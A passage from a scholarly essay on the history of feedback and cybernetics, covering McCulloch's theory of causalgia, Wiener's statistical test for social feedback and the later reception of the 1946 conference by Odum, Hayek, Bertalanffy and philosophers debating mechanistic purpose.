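In McCulloch's account in *Physiological Processes Underlying Psychoneuroses*, the trouble starts outside the spinal cord. When someone puts a hand into very hot water, fine nerve fibres signal heat and pain to the cord. The cord responds through the sympathetic nerves, which make the blood vessels divert blood from the skin to deeper tissues, so less heat enters the hand. This reflex is a negative feedback loop whose purpose is to keep the hand at its proper temperature.

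In McCulloch's account, damage to the nerve lets signals leak from one fibre to another. Outgoing sympathetic impulses set off impulses in the fibres that carry burning pain signals. These return to the cord and provoke more sympathetic impulses, which cause more pain. The injury has reversed the sign of the feedback, so a response that should reduce the incoming signals increases them. Because the gain is above one, the activity grows with each trip around the loop until the nerves can carry no more. McCulloch thought this was why patients could not tell heat from touch, or a weak stimulus from a strong one. Any input drove the loop to its maximum, so the loop no longer carried information about the hand and could not protect it.

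He had two experiments to support the leak:

- In 1944 Ragnar Granit stimulated the sympathetic fibres to a cat's limb and recorded the impulses that came back to the cord. He found a returning volley only after he had crushed the nerve.
- Earl Walker treated a patient with causalgia of the arm by cutting the sympathetic chain off from the spinal cord. The pain stopped, but for several days Walker could bring it back by stimulating the chain electrically.

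Together, Granit's and Walker's results are good evidence that sympathetic impulses can cause pain after an injury, but they don't establish a self-sustaining loop. Granit and Walker would have obtained the same results if the pain had no effect on the sympathetic impulses that caused it. To show that the loop sustains itself, someone would have had to determine its gain by measuring how much sympathetic activity the returning impulses produced.

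The lasting relief after a short block is better evidence for a loop, because blocking a loop at any point should stop the circulation. But if the gain were still above one, the next touch would start it again. McCulloch accepted this, writing that a temporary block could end a recent case in which the nerve was healing well, but that the trouble returned if the leak remained. Lasting relief might also have been a placebo effect.

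The theory became harder to test when treatment failed, because almost any result could be explained by saying that the loop had moved. If blocking the nerve did not help, McCulloch held that the circulating activity had moved into the spinal cord. If cutting the pain tracts in the cord did not help either, he held that it had moved into the brain. He had some independent evidence that the cord could be involved. In one patient, surgeons had cut the pain tracts on both sides of the cord and blocked the nerve above the wound, yet the foot still showed signs of heavy sympathetic activity. Margaret Kennard had also injected an irritant around the spinal cords of animals, which then behaved as if they had causalgia.

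Livingston's treatment followed from the same idea. After careful surgery on the wound, he gave patients a whirlpool bath for the painful limb and let them control how fast the water moved. McCulloch reported that those who could feel other sensations through the burning usually recovered without another operation. He supposed that touch signals were drawing nerve cells back out of the pain circuit. He gave no numbers and did not compare these patients with others who had only the surgery.

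Later researchers kept the idea that the spinal cord can amplify pain, but not Livingston's circuit as he described it. Melzack and Wall (1965), in *Pain Mechanisms*, thought he was perhaps the first to suggest specific nerve mechanisms for the way pain builds up in these patients. They accepted that some build-up occurs. Gentle rubbing could bring on severe pain up to 35 seconds later, too long a delay for slow fibres alone to explain. But they said that neither his mechanism nor its rivals had "received any substantial experimental verification".

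Their own theory also included feedback. Impulses in fine fibres set off positive feedback that exaggerates the effect of further impulses, while impulses in thick fibres, which respond to touch and vibration, set off negative feedback that reduces it. This offers another explanation of the whirlpool, since moving water would keep the thick fibres active.

Pain specialists now speak of central sensitization, which *Central Sensitization and Pain* defines as an increased response of pain-signalling cells in the brain and spinal cord to normal or weak input. This resembles Livingston's theory, but the cells can respond more strongly without impulses going round in a circle. However, *Cortical Potentiation in Chronic Neuropathic Pain and the Future Treatment*, a 2025 review, still describes a positive feedback loop in which the sensitized cord excites the brain and the brain sends back signals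 that excite the cord further.

Causalgia may also not be a single condition. The neurologist Ochoa objected that doctors apply such labels to patients with quite different physical or mental illnesses, and to some who are malingering. If so, a loop could be the right explanation for only some patients.

### Social records and the prevention of war

Members of the Macy group thought they saw feedback throughout social life. In his later summary of their meetings, McCulloch mentioned market fluctuations, arms races, and the banter that leads boys to fight. Anthropologists described isolated communities that kept themselves stable through rules about kinship, praise, blame, hazing and even eating. The examples from anthropology and public opinion that speakers gave at the Academy were never published. In all these cases, people had observed the behaviour and then interpreted it as feedback.

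Wiener proposed a statistical test for such interpretations. Suppose an investigator counts the hostile articles that newspapers in two rival countries, A and B, publish about the other country every week for many years. The investigator compares A's count for each week with B's count one week later, then two weeks later, and so on. If the correlation is strongest at three weeks, hostility in A may be influencing B with a delay of three weeks. The investigator then compares B's counts with A's later counts in the same way. Influence in both directions would mean a feedback loop. The feedback is positive if a rise in either country leads to a rise in the other, and negative if a rise in A leads to a rise in B but a rise in B leads to a fall in A.

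The investigator also has to correlate each series with its own past, because hostility in A that lasts for months will correlate with B's figures at many different delays.

As McCulloch and Pitts reported, the method works only if the correlation is less than perfect. Perfectly regular records would be useless. If hostility rose and fell every twelve weeks in both countries, with A three weeks ahead of B, one could equally well say that B was nine weeks ahead of A. Irregular events show which country leads, because an unexpected jump in A would appear in B three weeks later.

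The method can find patterns that a loop would produce, but ruling out a common cause takes other evidence. McCulloch therefore claimed too much when he said at the conference that it could detect causal connections. A rise in the price of grain, for example, might cause unrest in A at once and in B three weeks later, when B's stocks ran out. The hostile articles would then show the expected correlation even if neither country's press ever influenced the other's.

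It also needs a great deal of data. Two unrelated series of 20 independent observations will show a correlation above about 0.44 or below about -0.44 one time in twenty, so an investigator who tried 20 different delays should expect to find about one such correlation by chance. With 2,000 observations, the threshold falls to about 0.04. Most social records of the 1940s were yearly or monthly and covered a few decades at best. Successive figures also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent observations. Collecting data for longer only partly helps, because a country's press and government may change so much in fifty years that the early figures no longer describe the same system.

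Wiener himself doubted that the method suited social problems, because the records of human behaviour were too short. McCulloch was more hopeful in his closing paper, but he too said that the data, whether decisions, actions or opinions, had to come in long runs. He asked the social sciences only for such records, and expected that collecting them would take years. Until then, he thought, nobody could say whether negative feedback explained why groups are stable or seem to have purposes. He did not want sociologists to return to trying to improve the world, which he considered a task for arts such as medicine and engineering.

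Yet a few sentences earlier he had hoped for something of just this kind, a world society with "sufficient inverse feedback to prevent another and perhaps last holocaust". Since this was a long way off, he suggested that people might first learn to recognise the circuits that build up to open aggression and reduce the circuits' gain.

An arms race shows what reducing the gain would mean. Suppose country B adds 0.8 units of arms for every unit A adds, and A adds 1.5 for every unit B adds. The gain around the loop is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If A adds 10 units, B adds 8, A responds with 12, and in the next round A adds 14.4. If A instead matched B's additions one for one, the gain would be 0.8, and A's successive additions would be 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, totaling no more than 50. The feedback would still be positive, but the race would end. A could achieve this by restraining its response, without disarming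 or waiting for a world society to form.

McCulloch's larger hope raises more difficulties. Hutchinson's equation shows that negative feedback with a long delay can cause violent swings, so a society would need corrections that were quick as well as strong. Someone would also have to choose what the feedback should hold steady, since a police force that cracks down harder whenever protest grows is also a negative feedback device. Taylor observes that the Macy participants never asked who the engineers of social systems would be.

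## Whom did the ideas reach, and how were they received?

People outside the Macy group could learn its ideas by attending the Academy conference in October 1946 or by reading the *Annals* papers two years later. The printed papers mattered more than conference papers usually do, because the first five Macy meetings had no published transactions.

Little evidence survives about the people who attended. Pike's remarks, in the discussion printed with McCulloch and Pitts's paper, suggest that he fitted the new idea to an older one. He interpreted the control of breathing through Le Chatelier's principle, the chemical rule that a disturbed system changes in the direction that counteracts the disturbance. He responded seriously, but his remarks don't show that the conference changed his later work. Herr and MacColl had already learned about feedback through their jobs.

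Readers are easier to trace because they leave citations. But Wiener's *Cybernetics* also appeared in 1948 and covered some of the same ground, including the example of picking up a pencil, so an author who wrote about feedback in the 1950s, or even named Wiener, may never have seen the *Annals*. A citation to one of the papers shows that the author knew of it, but showing that the paper influenced the author's work requires more evidence, such as an earlier draft without the idea.

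Wiener's *Cybernetics* gave purpose a less prominent place than the conference did. *The Things We Do* points out that the book's index lists "purpose" only under "purpose tremor", a shaking that some patients develop when they reach for something. An index is a rough guide, though, and Wiener discusses the 1943 essay on purpose in the text.

McCulloch recalled that even the Macy group once grew so tired of the "far-flung uses" of feedback that its members agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of a conference. By the end of the fifth meeting, the group's interest was shifting to information and computing machines, and this shift had already begun when its papers came out in the *Annals*.

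### Odum and systems ecology

Howard T. Odum did more than anyone else to build a new field on Hutchinson's approach, but he probably did not learn that approach from the conference. Hutchinson was looking for graduate students who knew physics and chemistry. He took Odum on at Yale in 1947 and steered him towards studying how strontium moves through rocks, oceans and living things.

Odum's 1950 dissertation indicated that the ratio of calcium to strontium in the oceans had not changed for 40 million years, and he took this as evidence that the world's strontium formed a self-balancing system. Peter Taylor, the historian of ecology, regards the dissertation as an example of the approach in Hutchinson's conference paper. Odum's inference has the same weakness as Hutchinson's argument from persistence.

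In his dissertation, Odum described ecology as part of the study of steady states in all types of system, and he quoted Wiener's definition of cybernetics. Wiener coined the word in 1947, so Odum must have found the definition in a source later than the conference, most likely Wiener's book. Odum also attended one Macy meeting as Hutchinson's guest. In a 1986 interview with Taylor, he remembered the discussion as unruly and unilluminating.

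During the 1950s Odum measured how energy passed from plants to herbivores to carnivores in Silver Springs, Florida, and drew the flows as diagrams. He then built matching electrical circuits, adjusting the resistors until the currents were proportional to the measured flows. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission committed $360,000 to his study of a Puerto Rican rain forest, in which a large team compared the forest before and after three months of radiation. Later systems ecologists worked in a similar way, dividing an ecosystem into compartments, measuring the flows between them and turning the results into computer models. Taylor objects that they often treated this accounting of flows as if it represented the relations that produced them, the same difficulty as with Hutchinson's budgets.

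Other influences on Odum had nothing to do with the Macy group. The principle he valued most was that the systems that persist are those that command the most useful energy. He developed it from the work of the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka, whose *Elements of Physical Biology* appeared in 1925. He had learned about circuits as a boy from the book *The Boy Electrician*. Hutchinson was already promoting the study of energy and chemical flows in the early 1940s, and would presumably have taught it to Odum even without the conference. Odum's case is therefore much stronger evidence of his teacher's influence than of the conference's.

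### Readers of the *Annals*

At least some psychologists knew of the *Annals* papers twelve years after they appeared. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960), in which William Powers and two colleagues tried to rebuild psychology on feedback, lists the whole issue among its references. The list includes comments on several works, including a book by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, but none on the *Annals*, so the citation doesn't show what Powers and his colleagues took from the issue.

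Ernst von Glasersfeld read Wiener's paper in 1963. By then he had learned from Silvio Ceccato, the founder of a cybernetics centre in Milan, to think of meanings as structures that each speaker builds in their own mind. Wiener's example of the numbered telegram greetings seemed to confirm this, because the number means nothing to a clerk who doesn't have the list. Von Glasersfeld concluded that only signals, not meanings, travel between people. He wrote that for a long time Wiener's example was the only support his group had from outside for this view.

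Von Glasersfeld wrote his account from memory 31 years later, but he names the paper and the example, and his account shows that the *Annals* still had attentive readers long after *Cybernetics* appeared. The example supports only part of his conclusion. It shows that a receiver needs a code, but the telegraph clerks were all given the same printed list. It doesn't show whether children build the code for their first language by themselves, and von Glasersfeld acknowledged that, as far as he knew, Wiener had not raised that question.

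The best-documented reader is the economist Friedrich Hayek, because his drafts survive. His book *The Sensory Order* (1952) is a theory of how the brain turns nerve impulses into sensations. One passage describes how people correct a movement while making it. The brain compares sensory input with what it expected, and the difference indicates the correction. A footnote there cites *Cybernetics*, the *Annals* papers by Wiener and McCulloch, and several works by Ashby (misspelled "Ashley").

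Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, compared Hayek's book with its drafts. A draft completed on 25 December 1947 does not mention negative feedback, so Hayek must have added the passage later. Lewis reasonably attributes it to the works in the footnote, but the footnote does not show how much Hayek owed to each of them. Lewis traces one detail to Ashby's 1949 review of *Cybernetics*, namely that the higher brain centres set the goal and leave the movements to lower ones. The rest could have come from *Cybernetics* itself or from the *Annals*.

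Hayek had also formed his main ideas about purpose before he read any of these authors. The 1947 draft already explains purposeful action by a model in the brain that tries out possible actions in advance. Lewis shows that Hayek took this idea from *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) by Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge. Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, cites an earlier draft, from 1945, in which Hayek wrote that mechanical and mental processes differ only in degree. Oliva concludes that negative feedback gave Hayek scientific support for a view he already held.

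Frank had hoped that social scientists would make amazing advances with the new ideas. Hayek, a very prominent social scientist, first used them in psychology. Lewis finds no reference to negative feedback in Hayek's writings on markets until 1968, when he remarked that Adam Smith had clearly used the idea in 1776. By then Hayek had long since worked out how prices coordinate people's plans. According to Lewis, Hayek used feedback for a narrower argument, that standards of social justice do not apply to what markets produce. He reasoned that if people adjust their plans only when results differ from what they expected, some of them must be disappointed for a market to work.

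### Bertalanffy and the limits of feedback

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a friend of Hayek's from Vienna, founded general system theory, which looked for principles common to all kinds of systems. In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) quoted Frank's introduction to the *Annals* issue, in which Frank treated feedback, servomechanisms and circular processes as different names for much the same idea.

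Von Bertalanffy thought that feedback was only one kind of self-regulation, and not the most basic. As Oliva explains, he objected that a feedback device needs a fixed structure, such as a sensor, a switch and a furnace connected in a particular way, whereas an embryo has to build its structures first. Half of an early sea urchin embryo, once separated, can still grow into a typical larva, and so can two embryos fused together. Von Bertalanffy called this equifinality: a system reaches the same final state from different starting points and by different routes. He thought it was possible only in open systems, which exchange material with their surroundings. In his terms, the interactions in an open system provide primary regulation, and feedback devices add secondary regulation later.

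Equifinality alone does not distinguish the two kinds of regulation. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees whether it starts at 15 or 25. An open system can do the same without a sensor or switch. For example, a bath with a steady inflow and a drain that passes more water as the level rises will settle at the same level whether it starts nearly empty or nearly full. Von Bertalanffy would have counted this as primary regulation, but it is also negative feedback in Hutchinson's broad sense.

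Part of the disagreement is about how widely to use the word "feedback". Von Bertalanffy's stronger point is that feedback does not explain where a system's structure comes from. An engineer can explain how a thermostat holds a temperature by describing its parts, but this does not explain how a system could produce those parts, or replace them after losing half. McCulloch's account of learning, in which activity changes the connections between nerve cells, partly addressed this. Hayek made a similar division in his later work. Oliva finds that he used feedback to explain how a market works under given rules, and a separate theory of cultural evolution to explain how the rules change.

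### The dispute of 1950

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed Richard Taylor's criticism of the 1943 essay on purpose, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Taylor was a philosopher at Brown University, not the historian Peter Taylor.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor was answering the 1943 essay, not the conference. He explained that the essay had become newly significant because scientists and others were paying attention to *Cybernetics*. His notes cite the essay and the book but none of the *Annals* papers. The dispute is therefore evidence of the book's reach, although its arguments apply equally to what McCulloch said at the Academy.

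Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had built up their definition in steps:

- Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings.
- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.
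- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it.

Taylor pointed out that on the first definition a still object "behaves" if other things move around it, so a lamp-post behaves whenever a car drives past. He was right, but the problem is minor. The lamp-post supplies no energy, so its behaviour isn't active and can't be purposeful.

His complaint about "correlation" is more serious. The three authors gave the word no special meaning, so he took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Almost every process ends in some relation to something. For example, a clock's spring might run down just as a church bell strikes noon. The clock supplies its own energy, its final condition coincides with another event, and an observer could interpret its running as directed to that moment. The definition of purposeful behaviour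 is therefore too wide, because it includes this clock even though the three authors had expressly denied that clocks are purposeful.

The requirement of feedback excludes a clock, which does not adjust if its bell is late, but not a torpedo that turns when its target ship does. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" explained feedback as control by the object's distance from a goal, so one must know the goal before identifying the feedback. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

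In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier essay. They replied that purpose has to be recognisable from what an object does. They argued that if a car follows a man down a road as if to run him over, the analysis of its behaviour should be the same whether a person or a machine is steering. They thought that scientists could make progress with human behaviour only by methods that also work for machines. The example shows that an observer can have the same evidence of purpose in both cases, but not that having a purpose is nothing more than behaving in that way.

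They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. In his rejoinder he admitted this but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He was right, since a counterexample does not depend on having a better definition. He explained purposeful behaviour by the agent's desires and beliefs, including ones the agent has never thought about, and added that people can know their purposes without watching their own behaviour.

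An explanation by beliefs works particularly well for a man who searches a dark room for matches that are not there, because he believes that they are. According to the 1943 essay, purposeful behavior requires some signals from the goal, but absent matches send none. A defender of feedback can respond by placing the goal inside the searcher, as Hayek did when he wrote of the brain comparing sensory signals with what it expects. On this account, the man keeps searching because nothing he touches feels like a matchbox.

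Powers and his colleagues proposed a "test of significant variable" that also partly answers Taylor's doubt about identifying goals. The experimenter disturbs something and sees whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance. If someone holds a candle near a thermostat, the furnace stays off and the room gets cold, so the device must be regulating the temperature of its metal strip. The experimenter can discover this without knowing what anyone wanted, but will not learn from the test that the householder wanted a warm room.

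In the rejoinder Taylor also questioned how new the 1943 theory was, noting that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had put forward a virtually identical thesis in 1917. Perry had even used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

### Ends that come from a maker

Philosophers still base an objection on the gap between what a thermostat regulates and what its owner wants. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a machine gets its purpose from the people who make or use it, whereas an organism's purposes are its own. On his view, a goal must belong to an agent, and theories that model organisms on machines leave the agent out. He thinks these theories explain purpose in the wrong order, because a machine's purpose already depends on the purposes of living things.

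Mistakes make the objection clearer. Suppose a torpedo that steers by engine noise hits a decoy that makes the same noise. The feedback loop has worked correctly, because its error has fallen to zero. The torpedo has failed only because the navy wanted to sink a ship. A frog that swallows a pebble instead of a fly has also been fooled, but it will starve if it keeps doing so. The standard by which it has failed seems to come from the frog's own life.

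The 1943 essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues offers a partial answer by distinguishing being designed for a purpose from behaving purposefully. A clock is designed for a purpose but does not pursue a goal when it runs. A target-seeking torpedo does pursue one, and they called it intrinsically purposeful. It would keep chasing the ship even if its makers had died, so on this view, where a goal came from is a separate question from whether it now controls behaviour.

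The answer is stronger when one considers where an organism's goals come from. The frog did not choose to hunt flies. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, whose theory Nahas criticises, held that organisms pursue goals because they follow a genetic program produced by natural selection. If a goal with an outside origin must belong to someone else, the frog's goals are not its own either. People also get many of their aims from parents and teachers, but few would say that those aims therefore belong to the parents and teachers.

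Nahas can reply that natural selection has no goals, so the frog's goals could not belong to anyone else. He can also point to a difference that does not depend on origins: the frog's feedback loops maintain the frog, and they stop if it dies. A thermostat works equally well whether or not the room is comfortable, and nothing it achieves keeps it in repair. This difference counts against the view that feedback alone is enough for having ends of one's own. But it is a difference in what the loops maintain, so it does not refute the conference's more modest claim that feedback explains how an end can guide behaviour without any cause acting from the future.
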